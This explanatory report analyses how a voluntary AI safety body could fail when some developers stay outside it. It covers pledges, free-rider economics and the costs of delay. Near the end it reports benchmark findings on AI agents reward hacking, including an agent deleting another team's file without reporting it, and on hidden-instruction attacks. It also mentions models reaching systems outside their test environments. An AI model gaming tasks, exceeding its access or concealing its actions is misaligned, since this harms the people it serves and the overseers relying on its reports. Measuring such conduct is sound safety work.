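# How a voluntary AI safety body could fail if some developers stay outside it and race ahead

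## What is a voluntary AI safety body, and what does it mean to stay outside it?

A voluntary AI safety body is an organisation, or a standing agreement between developers, whose safety rules bind only the developers that choose to join. A member is a developer that joins and accepts the rules. An outsider is a developer that has not joined but could build frontier AI, meaning AI that matches the most capable systems of its time. A military laboratory able to train a frontier model counts as an outsider even if it never sells anything, but a startup that adapts other companies' models does not.

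In July 2026, Google DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis called for a US standards body to test the most capable models in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. Developers would at first hand over their models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. By September, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning their own body without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026).

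Rules of this kind take time to follow. While a member spends a month on review, a developer that skips the review can sell a newer model. If one capable developer stays out and races (develops as fast as it can), it may gain customers and ground on the members, who may then decide they can no longer keep following their own rules.

### What a self-regulatory organisation does

Most of the 2026 proposals borrow a model from finance, the self-regulatory organisation (SRO). An SRO is run by an industry and sets and enforces rules for its members, sometimes under a government agency. The proposals usually draw on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which polices American brokerage firms under a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Thomas (2026) explains how FINRA works in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*. FINRA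 drafts rules on matters such as record-keeping, fraud and the supervision of employees, and the SEC approves them. FINRA's staff then examine firms and investigate suspected breaches. A firm that breaks the rules may face a fine, a suspension or a permanent bar, and can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court. More than 3,000 firms belong, and industry fees fund FINRA's $1.3 billion budget.

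A brokerage firm must be a FINRA member to trade securities, which gives FINRA's penalties their force. The Cato Institute lists expulsion among the powers of FINRA and its predecessors, and expulsion is ruinous for a broker. A voluntary AI safety body that expels a developer only makes it an outsider, free to keep building as before.

In AI, such a body would first set standards for which tests a model must pass before release and which results call for further safeguards. Inspectors would then check that developers follow them. In *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, Thomas (2026) proposes that staff audit the choice of training data, the training itself and the monitoring after release. The audits would also cover models that a developer uses only internally. The body could also certify outside auditors and share findings about dangerous model behaviour with its members. Thomas's earlier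 article gives an example in which a model scores above a set threshold on a test of biological risk, so its developer must run further tests before release. If the developer releases the model without running them, the self-regulatory organisation can suspend it and impose a fine.

In that design, federal law backs the fine, and every frontier developer has to belong. A voluntary body would have to enforce its penalties through a contract, and a member that found them too harsh could resign, unless the contract also penalized leaving.

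The body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning, with the working title Standards Authority for Frontier AI, would be voluntary. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that its standards would govern how developers test models before release, how they report accidents and near misses, and who may work as an outside auditor. The companies first wanted federal oversight, but a draft White House executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration. Nobody had yet set out the body's enforcement powers. Its membership rules were also undecided, according to *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李, 2026), a Chinese-language account of The Information's report. That account also says the first round of evaluations would probably leave out Meta and many developers of open models, whose weights anyone can download.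 The plan therefore copies several of FINRA's functions but, at least for now, not its legal requirement to join.

A voluntary body can be a standing agreement, such as the White House accord, rather than a separate organisation. The accord's signatories agreed to hire external auditors by the end of 2026, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

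### Worley's proposal of 2018

The idea of an SRO for AI predates all of these plans. In March 2018, Worley (2018) proposed one in *Avoiding AI Races Through Self-Regulation* for artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work. Worley worried that companies, universities and militaries had reason to rush and neglect safety, because whoever built AGI first stood to gain a large market and strategic advantage. The SRO was meant to change those incentives so that developers would cooperate.

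Worley used the term SRO more loosely than Thomas does, for non-governmental bodies that companies and individuals set up as voluntary regulators. Such bodies usually have no legal power. They attract members by favouring those who join and shunning those who do not. Worley's *Avoiding AGI races through self-regulation*, a longer version of the proposal from November 2018, reviews several of these bodies, and their record is mixed. Buildings that met the US Green Building Council's voluntary standard appeared to save 10% to 20% in operating costs. But financial self-regulation had come to look like a failure after the 2008 crisis, and governments were replacing it with their own rules.

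Worley saw several reasons to have an SRO. It could certify the safety work of AGI researchers and coordinate projects that would otherwise compete. It could stay neutral between companies and nations, and put people who understand AGI safety in charge before less qualified authorities took over. It might also be a clearing house for research money and improve the standing of safety work among the researchers who build the systems.

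But the SRO might turn into a guild that shuts out qualified researchers. It might make the public think more was happening than was the case, or create the wrong incentives and make AGI less safe. It might also draw money and effort away from technical research. Worley thought the benefits outweighed these risks as long as the body was well managed, kept to safety and followed the research. In September 2026 the head of the Canadian company Cohere raised a concern similar to the one about a guild, accusing the dominant American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

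In the November version, Worley was also rather gloomy about membership, arguing that professionals join an SRO when they expect that the government would otherwise regulate them, at greater cost and with less skill. In 2018 the public was not pressing lawmakers to regulate AGI, so an SRO founded then might well have failed to attract members. Worley recommended planning for one and waiting for conditions to change. They have since changed only in part. *United States*, Tam's overview from late November 2026, describes several bipartisan bills in Congress that would require audits and testing before release. None had become law, and federal safeguards remained mostly voluntary.

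### The tenth developer

Three days after Worley's post appeared on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, a reader asked what would stop a tenth organisation from going ahead without oversight if nine others joined. Any voluntary body faces this problem. The reader also suspected that the rules could put members at a disadvantage and reward staying out, if unrestricted developers were more likely to reach AGI first.

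Worley replied that an SRO could draw developers in by sharing ideas among members, by social and possibly legal penalties for staying out, or by acting as a cartel that locks non-members out of the market. Worley also agreed that an SRO looked like a step towards legal oversight, since governments could give the existing organisation an official role.

The reader's objection contains two claims, and either could be true without the other. The first is that nine cautious developers have no power over a tenth that stays out. The second is that the rules make staying out profitable. A remedy for the first problem, such as a court order, would not by itself make joining attractive, and an attractive membership offer would not restrain a developer that turned it down.

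The objection also concerns a weak point in the proposal. Worley's payoff table, which compares racing with cooperating for two companies, assumes that the racer pretends to cooperate and races in secret. Two of Worley's main remedies, inspections and contractual penalties, are well suited to that kind of cheating but do not apply to a developer that has signed nothing. Worley also included the compulsory shutdown of any AGI built outside the arrangement, which would apply to an outsider, but conceded that some of the measures might need states to enforce them.

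The same difficulty arose with Hassabis's proposal in July 2026. ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action on AI safety* found it unclear why developers in other countries would submit to an American body. The only incentive it identified was the prospect that models would eventually have to pass the body's tests to enter the US market. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) reported that the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio accepted the pragmatic case for starting with a voluntary scheme but wanted a clear route to a mandatory one.

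### Free riders, public goods and a private prize

Economists call something a public good when nobody can keep others from enjoying it and one person's enjoyment leaves no less for everyone else. Such goods are hard to fund. The philosopher of technology Juvshik illustrates the problem with a city subway in the essay *AI exemplifies the ‘free rider’ problem*.

Suppose a subway that anyone can ride, whether or not they helped pay for it, would be worth $300 a year to each of a city's 100,000 residents and would cost each of them $100. If everyone pays, everyone comes out $200 ahead. A resident who keeps the $100 while the others pay shrinks the budget by only one part in 100,000, still rides, and comes out $300 ahead. But if every resident reasons this way and keeps the money, the city has no subway. In a collective action problem like this one, the group gains if everybody contributes, but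 each person does better by leaving the contributing to others. Someone who benefits without paying a share is called a free rider.

A lower risk of catastrophe is a public good because nobody can be excluded from it. If the members of a safety body make a disaster less likely, the owners, staff and customers of a developer outside the body are safer too, whether or not that developer helped. A subway with turnstiles, by contrast, is not strictly a public good, because the city can keep people out. Juvshik calls AI itself a public good, which seems too loose, since a company can refuse to sell access to its model.

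Only part of safety has this character. A developer benefits directly from making a model that follows instructions reliably and keeps customers' data private, because such a model is easier to sell. Work to prevent a model from helping with biological weapons, or from escaping human control, mostly protects people who will never pay the developer anything. The threat of lawsuits does not make up for this missing incentive. Thomas argues that a developer will discount its liability for a catastrophe because the damages would far exceed what it could pay. Left to itself, a developer will therefore probably invest a good deal in the safety that customers notice and too little in the rest.

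By contrast, the company that is first gets the customers and investment for itself, often taking them from a rival. According to Thomas, a company that spends longer on safety releases its models later and loses customers, and may then lose the investors whose money it needs to train the next model. An outsider that wins the race gets all of the benefits of being first but bears only part of the added danger.

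The subway comparison understates the problem in two ways. The subway has 100,000 contributors, but Thomas expects an AI SRO to have perhaps a dozen, so a single absence removes a large share of the contributions. An outsider that races ahead may also create the danger that the members are trying to reduce, whereas a fare dodger only fails to contribute. Kahn gives the example of a government that builds a powerful model for military use. It would not care about access to the US market, and its model could still threaten people everywhere.

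### Four ways for a voluntary body to fail

People often run together four failures that need different remedies.

A developer may never join. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has rejected industry-wide coordination on safety standards and holds that each company should answer for its own products, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026). A company with this view might still test its models with great care, in which case its absence would do the members little harm. The problem is a developer that stays out and uses its freedom to move faster.

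A developer may join and cheat. PauseAI (2025), a campaign group, accused Google DeepMind of breaking the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which Google had signed at a summit in Seoul in 2024, by releasing the model Gemini 2.5 Pro without the promised transparency about testing. Anybody could notice a missing disclosure. Inspections are meant to catch a member that secretly skips the tests themselves, which would be much harder to detect.

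A developer may join and then leave. The nearest case in Thomas's account is Anthropic, which dropped a safety guarantee for new models and explained that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic had made that guarantee on its own, but a member of a voluntary body could give the same reason for resigning.

Finally, a newcomer may reach the frontier after the body has formed. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which almost equalled the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic much sooner than many had expected, as Kahn reported. A body that enrolled every frontier developer on its first day could therefore have an outsider a year later. A voluntary body could only invite the newcomer to join, whereas Thomas's compulsory SRO would take in any developer whose model used at least 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations in training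 and would let the supervising agency designate others case by case.

This report is about developers that never join the body. It considers members that cheat or leave, and new developers that start up outside it, only where an existing outsider is the cause. A member losing customers to an outsider has a reason to skip tests in secret or resign, and investors who see an outsider prosper have a reason to fund another.

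## Who has stayed outside the AI safety pledges made so far?

Most developers of powerful AI models have signed at least one safety pledge, but few have signed them all, so which developers count as outsiders depends on the pledge. Meta signed the White House accord of September 2026 after refusing the European Union's code of practice in 2025. Microsoft and Amazon signed the code but not the accord.

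The table shows where ten developers stood on five arrangements at the dates given.

| Developer | White House commitments (2023–24) | Frontier Model Forum (end of 2024) | Seoul commitments (first signatories, May 2024) | EU Code of Practice (August 2025) | White House accord (September 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
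| Google | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Amazon | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| xAI | No | No | Yes | One chapter | Yes |
| Nvidia | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| Zhipu | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| DeepSeek | No | No | No | No | No |

The table omits two arrangements. The US government tests new models under secret rules, and Chinese companies have their own pledge, which DeepSeek has signed.

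### The 2023 White House commitments and the Frontier Model Forum

In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight promises to the Biden administration. Eight more companies signed in September, and Apple followed in July 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes the promises and scores how well the 16 companies kept them.

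The companies promised to attack their own models to find flaws (red-teaming), share information about dangers with governments and one another, and protect their model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. They also promised to pay people who reported vulnerabilities, mark AI-generated content, publish what their models could and could not do, and support research on social risks and on problems such as climate change.

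The July version applied only to models more powerful than any yet released, so a company slightly behind the frontier could sign without taking on any obligations for the models it was selling. The September version applied to any model more powerful than the signatory's own best, which mostly fixed this problem.

No Chinese company signed, and xAI, which Elon Musk launched in the same month as the first round, did not sign either. Wang and colleagues do not explain either absence.

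Companies faced no penalty for breaking their commitments, and the White House set up no way to check whether they kept them. After Donald Trump won the 2024 election, a reporter asked all 16 companies whether they still planned to honor their commitments. Only a handful would say so publicly, according to FedScoop's *Where Biden's voluntary AI commitments go from here*. Inflection said its commitments stood, while Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment. Those that declined had not necessarily withdrawn, but the terms let any company withdraw without telling anyone.

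Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024, but neither xAI nor Nvidia was a member at the end of that year. The Forum is a non-profit industry association that publishes technical reports, partly to help developers carry out voluntary commitments. The reports are guidance, so members don't have to follow them.

### The Seoul commitments and the Chinese pledge

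The British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The first 16 signatories promised to decide in advance which capabilities would be too dangerous and what they would do if a model developed them. This time xAI signed. *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025) reports that Zhipu was the only Chinese frontier developer to sign.

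The organisers had approached Chinese companies before the summit. Singer does not explain why the others stayed out, but cautions that they did not necessarily lack interest. The visible consequence of breaching a pledge has been bad publicity, such as PauseAI gave Google DeepMind over Gemini 2.5 Pro.

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments. Sixteen of them had not signed the Seoul commitments. Much of the content is the same, including promises of red-teaming, openness about what the companies' models can and cannot do, and internal structures for security. Some of the wording is identical, and Singer thinks the Seoul text directly inspired the Chinese one.

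Unlike the Chinese commitments, the Seoul commitments centre on red lines that a developer should not cross. The Chinese commitments go further on the security of data and critical infrastructure, and they include a line on safeguards for open-source models. Singer suggests that red lines may have looked too restrictive when the Chinese government wanted to show that it was embracing AI.

The Chinese pledge also has more state backing. A think tank under China's industry ministry announced it, and an industry alliance guided by the ministry led the work. In 2019 and 2020 the same alliance produced a "self-discipline" pledge that later became the basis for binding rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. A Chinese company might reasonably treat the 2024 promises as a preview of regulation.

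DeepSeek is therefore outside every arrangement in the table, but it does have some rules. The main thing missing from its pledge is a promise to hold a model back at a specified level of danger, which is probably the promise that matters most in a race.

### The EU Code of Practice

The European Commission published its code of practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025. Signing the code is voluntary, but the EU's AI Act already binds companies that offer such models in Europe, and signing is one way for them to show that they comply. The code has chapters on transparency, copyright and, for the most capable models, safety and security.

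Meta refused to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said the code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the AI Act. Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. It called the copyright part an overreach and said other requirements would harm innovation.

Companies rarely explain a missing signature as openly as Meta did when it refused to sign the EU's AI code of practice. Meta must still show in some other way that it complies with the EU AI Act, and a company that breaches the Act can be fined under it whether or not it signed the code. xAI accepted the code's safety chapter while objecting to the rest, so an incomplete signature is not always a rejection of safety rules.

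### Government testing in 2026

By the end of 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic had agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute examine their models. In May 2026, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to share early versions of their models with the institute's successor, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, according to GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*.

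On 2 June Trump signed an executive order asking developers to submit their most powerful models for government testing up to 30 days before release. The order expressly rules out any compulsory licence or clearance (Prairie Public, *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models*, 2026), so a developer can skip the test without breaking the law.

An earlier draft allowed 90 days for review. Trump had planned to sign it in May, but Musk, Zuckerberg and the venture capitalist David Sacks telephoned to object, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Executive Order Signed* (2026). They argued that even a voluntary 90-day review would slow American companies relative to their Chinese competitors. OpenAI had supported the 90-day version. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the shorter version "gets the balance right", and Google and Anthropic also praised it, according to Hürriyet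 Daily News' *Trump signs AI order giving government access to powerful models*. Fear of competition from Chinese developers, who were outside the scheme, therefore helped to cut the review period by two-thirds before any company had joined.

It is hard to know who is outside this arrangement. In August, officials showed a draft of the testing framework to Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and several smaller companies, but the White House had no plans to publish it, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). Only a select group of companies would know the details. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that smaller developers were unhappy about this. Some developers may be outside only because officials haven't shown them the rules.

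Developers that stay out could still face government action. In June the government placed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which in effect took both models off the market, then worked with the company on their security before making them available again. Forlini does not connect this with any refusal to be tested, but a developer thinking of skipping the voluntary review would know it had happened.

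### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

By late September 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had all disclosed incidents in which models reached systems outside their test environments. On 29 September, Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI in general. The signatories agreed to set up four layers of control, according to Infosecurity Magazine.

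1. The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release. The monitoring covers cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the same controls.
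4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company acts on what they find.

None of the accord's four layers requires a company to delay a release or stop training a model. The accord is therefore much less demanding than the 90-day review that Musk and Zuckerberg fought in May, and both of them signed it.

The other signatories were Sundar Pichai for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Greg Brockman for OpenAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. Musk signed for xAI, which had merged into his company SpaceX in February, so later statements list SpaceX instead.

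Zuckerberg was the accord's main author, according to *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026). The idea came from a conversation with House Speaker Mike Johnson at a state dinner for Chinese president Xi Jinping. Zuckerberg circulated a draft before the White House lunch on 29 September, and Huang helped gather support among the guests.

A developer that rejects industry-wide coordination on safety standards could still sign the White House accord. The accord, quoted at length in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), starts from the premise that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". Each signatory builds its own controls and picks its own auditor. The only joint duty is to meet regularly and work out standards and best practices. Meta can accept these terms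 and still stay out of the body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning.

Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the lunch but did not sign. Neither did Lisa Su of the chip maker AMD or Alex Karp and Shyam Sankar of Palantir, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Neither Stan nor the Hindustan Times reports a reason. Microsoft and Amazon come closest to being outsiders in the sense used here, since both develop their own large models. But both had signed the 2023 commitments and joined the Frontier Model Forum, and Microsoft had agreed to government testing only four months before the lunch, so the missing signatures are weak evidence that either company opposes safety rules.

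A signatory that breaks the accord faces no penalty. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". The signatories also did not agree on a common auditor or testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, so two companies could pass very different audits.

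The accord originally had no timetable. On 3 December, representatives of the six companies met the administration's AI task force and agreed on some dates, listed in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire its external auditor and announce a roadmap for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls in place. It will also "aim", in White House wording quoted by CNA, to have its independent board committee meet by then to review compliance.

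These dates make it possible to catch a company that does nothing, but they are much less useful for catching one that does the minimum. The standards due in January are internal, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, so a company could meet every date before its auditor had examined any models.

The signatories also agreed to coordinate their efforts through the Frontier Model Forum, according to TNOnline's *EUA* (2026), a Brazilian report on the meeting. Microsoft did not sign the accord, but it is a founder of the Forum and could join the work that way. The task force, which Trump announced on 4 October, has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). Its report is due around the time of the companies' last deadline.

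Signatories and officials disagree about what the accord is for. Amodei and Zuckerberg called it a start, and the text says it may one day make sense to turn the four layers into law. According to Basu, Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, treated it as proof that the companies were already "accepting responsibility".

### Does membership predict conduct?

If members of these arrangements behaved much better than everyone else, a list of outsiders would also be a rough list of dangerous developers. The best test so far of whether they do is by Wang and colleagues, who split the eight White House promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats. They searched each company's own publications up to the end of 2024 for evidence that it met each indicator. Two of the researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator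 and agreed on 363, and the whole team settled the rest.

The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero on protecting their model weights, but all of them published what their models could do. That fits the economics of safety as a public good, since describing a model's capabilities helps to sell it. Only OpenAI and Anthropic met the indicator on sharing non-public information with the government.

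The conduct of companies that signed the White House commitments therefore varied widely. Membership of the Frontier Model Forum was a much better guide to conduct than signing. The Forum's six members took the top six places and averaged 74%, against 41% for the other ten companies. The first seven companies to sign in 2023 also did better than the second group, by 69% to 45%, but six of those seven were the Forum's members. The seventh, Inflection, never joined the Forum and scored 37%. One company is weak evidence, but its score suggests that signing early had little to do with the first group's higher average.

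Forum membership did earn companies some points directly. One of the 30 indicators is whether a company belongs to a body that shares information on risks, and the researchers awarded it mostly to Forum members. But that indicator is worth only about 3 percentage points, so it can explain little of the 34-point gap.

A more serious problem is that the Forum's members are large developers with flagship models to document, whereas the ten others include firms such as Salesforce and Palantir, for which some of the promises made little sense. The study also measures disclosure, so a company that guards its weights well but doesn't disclose how scores zero. The Forum may have improved its members' conduct or just attracted companies that already published a lot.

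Wang and colleagues did not score any company that had refused to sign, so their results cannot show whether signatories behave better than outsiders. The results also cannot show what the promises changed. As FedScoop pointed out, it is unclear whether companies would have done the work without the pledge.

Safety tests include models from some developers outside the pledges. In December 2026 the startup Gray Swan launched a tracker that runs leading models through 17 safety benchmarks. One benchmark measures reward hacking, in which an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks on its own) finds a way to score well without doing the job properly. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that this test has 25 scenarios and that Gray Swan repeats each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store deleted a large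 file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

Models from signatories of the White House accord span almost the whole range of cheating rates. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of cases and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1%, while xAI's Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Open-weight models from Nvidia, which signed the accord, were among the worst performers, as were those from Moonshot and Z.ai (the name Zhipu now uses abroad), two Chinese developers that did not sign. Whether a developer publishes its weights seems to be a better guide to these results than whether it signed, though Google's closed Gemini 3.8 Flash is an exception.

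The ranking also changes with the test. Google's models came out near the bottom on one benchmark but at the top on another, in which Gray Swan measured how often an attacker could take control of a model by hiding instructions in the material it was reading. Attackers succeeded 2.3% and 2.5% of the time against two of Google's Gemini 4 models, and 94.3% of the time against an Nvidia model.

CheatBench, a benchmark from the non-profit Center for AI Safety, shows a similar pattern and includes a Chinese developer. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had an 11% probability of cheating and Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 had 39%, according to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*. Gemini and DeepSeek were both at 75%, and Grok was at 78%. DeepSeek, which had not signed the accord, did no worse than two signatories, Google and xAI.

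Neither benchmark is a fair test of the accord, which was two months old when Gray Swan published and had not yet reached its first deadline. They also measure how models behave, which is only part of how a company behaves. A developer might test a badly behaved model thoroughly and report the results honestly. But in December 2026 the accord's six signatures were a poor guide to which models were safe, because the signatories' models included some of the best and some of the worst.

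## When does a developer gain more by staying out?

A developer gains more by staying out when it values the head start from ignoring the rules more than the safety and other benefits of joining. Worley's 2018 proposal for an AGI self-regulatory organisation includes a small worked example of this choice. Worley made up the amounts, but the example shows which quantities matter, and evidence from 2026 gives a rough idea of how large some of them are.

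### Worley's example in trillions of dollars

Two companies are trying to build AGI. Building it costs each of them $1 trillion, and the market for it is worth $4 trillion. The company that finishes first takes the whole market and makes a $3 trillion profit, while the other loses the $1 trillion it spent. If they finish together, they split the market and make a $1 trillion profit each.

Each company can either cooperate, which means developing at a safe pace, or race. A racer always beats a cooperator. Two racers are evenly matched, so each makes $1 trillion on average. The table gives company A's profit and then company B's, in trillions of dollars.

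| | B cooperates | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 1, 1 | −1, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, −1 | 1, 1 |

If company B cooperates, company A makes $3 trillion by racing and $1 trillion by cooperating. If B races, A makes $1 trillion by racing and loses $1 trillion by cooperating. Either way, A is $2 trillion better off racing, so it doesn't need to guess what B will do. The same is true for B. Worley therefore concluded that a company would prefer to cooperate only if racing carried penalties of more than $2 trillion.

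In this example, two racers make exactly as much money as two cooperators, whereas in the usual prisoner's dilemma, two players who both act selfishly end up worse off than if both had cooperated. Everyone else loses from the race, and Worley uses a separate table for humanity in which any racing is infinitely bad. These companies therefore have no financial reason to want a safety body. They would need to fear a disaster for themselves or care about other people. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, argue that many people in AI companies do care, and treat the company that wants only profit as a worst case.

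Worley's trillions, which looked fanciful in 2018, are now roughly the right size. Estimates valued Anthropic at $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion before it went public in November 2026, according to The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects*. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts the company's commitments to buy computing power at about $800 billion.

### A penalty that reaches only members

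Suppose a safety body writes a penalty of $2.5 trillion into its membership contract. A member that makes $3 trillion by racing in secret and gets caught keeps only $0.5 trillion, less than the $1 trillion it would have made by following the rules, so the penalty gives members a reason to comply. But a developer that never signed the contract doesn't owe the penalty, so it keeps the full $3 trillion it makes by racing.

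A heavier penalty discourages members from breaking the rules, but it doesn't make joining more attractive and may even put developers off. If inspectors had a 2% chance of wrongly finding a member guilty, a $2.5 trillion penalty would cost an honest member $50 billion on average.

The penalty would also be hard to collect. Anthropic had about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments in mid-2026, according to thezvi, and the whole company was probably worth less than the penalty. If inspectors caught only half of all cheats, the penalty would have to exceed $4 trillion. Contracts could still work for smaller violations, such as skipping a single test, where the gain from cheating is millions or billions of dollars.

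### The participation condition

A developer that weighs only its own interests will join if the benefits of membership, plus the value to it of the risk that its joining removes, exceed the direct costs of membership plus the value of its lost chance of being first. Economists call a requirement of this kind a participation condition. As an inequality:

*B* + *rD* > *C* + *qV*

- *B* is the value of membership itself, such as access to shared research.
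- *r* is how much this developer's joining lowers the probability of a disaster, and *D* is what a disaster would cost the developer, including the profit it would otherwise have made.
- *C* is the direct cost of membership, such as audits and legal exposure.
- *q* is how much joining lowers the developer's chance of being first, and *V* is the difference in profit between winning and losing.

In Worley's example, *V* is $4 trillion, the difference between making $3 trillion and losing $1 trillion. If the rival cooperates, joining turns a certain win into an even split. If the rival races, joining turns an even contest into a certain loss. Either way *q* is one half, so *qV* is $2 trillion. Worley's profit table includes nothing to offset this loss, so nobody joins.

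Only the risk that the developer itself removes counts towards *r*, since a free rider enjoys the safety that other members produce anyway.

The condition also suggests that close challengers are the hardest developers to attract, because they have the most to lose by joining. A developer with a long lead can follow the rules and still be first, so its *q* is small, and one that is far behind wasn't going to win anyway. AI has several close challengers. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports Amodei's observation that leading American companies are often only a few months apart.

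One percentage point of *q* is worth $40 billion in Worley's example, far more than an audit costs. So rules that slow a developer down probably affect its decision about joining much more than the bills it has to pay do.

### The cost of delay

No AI safety body with demanding rules exists yet, so the best evidence of what developers would give up by joining one comes from precautions they have taken on their own. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic announced that it had put off pre-training its next frontier model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Pre-training is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. Mathur reports that Anthropic wanted the time to better protect its model weights and improve the model's alignment with human values.

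Anthropic also adopted a 14-day wait after training a model that advances the frontier. During that time, it will not use the model for research aimed at making later models more capable, though it may use it for safety research. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical essay on the announcement, describes the rule and adds that Amodei wants Congress to make every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days.

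These delays are long compared with developers' leads, and they can be converted very roughly into capability. The evaluator METR measures the length of task that a model completes half the time, counted as the working time a skilled human would need. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that models are quickly getting better at the skills that AI research needs. The table uses an assumed doubling time of 3.6 months, so task length grows by a factor of 2<sup>*d*/3.6</sup> in *d* months.

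| Delay | Share of a three-month lead | Growth in task length meanwhile |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About a sixth | 1.1 times |
| Six weeks | Almost half | 1.3 times |
| 60 days | Two-thirds | 1.5 times |
| 90 days | All of it | 1.8 times |

The last column shows what an outsider would gain if it kept up that assumed pace while a member made no progress. In practice, a member would keep working during a delay. Anthropic released two new models on 9 November, after it had decided on the delay, and its researchers could keep preparing the next one.

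METR's tasks may also be a poor guide to real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares METR's trend with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. On real research work, the tasks that models could finish were much shorter than the trend implied, and their length grew much more slowly from June to October. If Naam is right, a six-week delay reduces useful capability by considerably less than a factor of 1.3.

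A delay that applies to every model, however, puts a member further behind with each generation. If an outsider trains a new generation every six months and a member has to add three idle months to each, then after 18 months the outsider has finished its third generation and the member its second. Anthropic's postponement happens once, so it shifts the schedule without slowing later work.

A survey of OpenAI's researchers gives some idea of how much research a developer could lose by waiting. *Research acceleration* reports that the company asked them what they would give up to keep frontier coding agents for three months. The median answer was 30% of their team's computing power or, in a separate question, 40% of its staff. That is a lot to give up for a period about as long as Amodei's 90 days. But the survey was about losing frontier agents altogether, and a developer that waits before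 using its newest model still has the previous one.

Delay also costs revenue. Anthropic said in its prospectus for investors that new models drive customers' use of its products and therefore its revenue (Wang and Soni, *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*, 2026). It also warned that safety measures might slow its progress relative to competitors (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month*, 2026).

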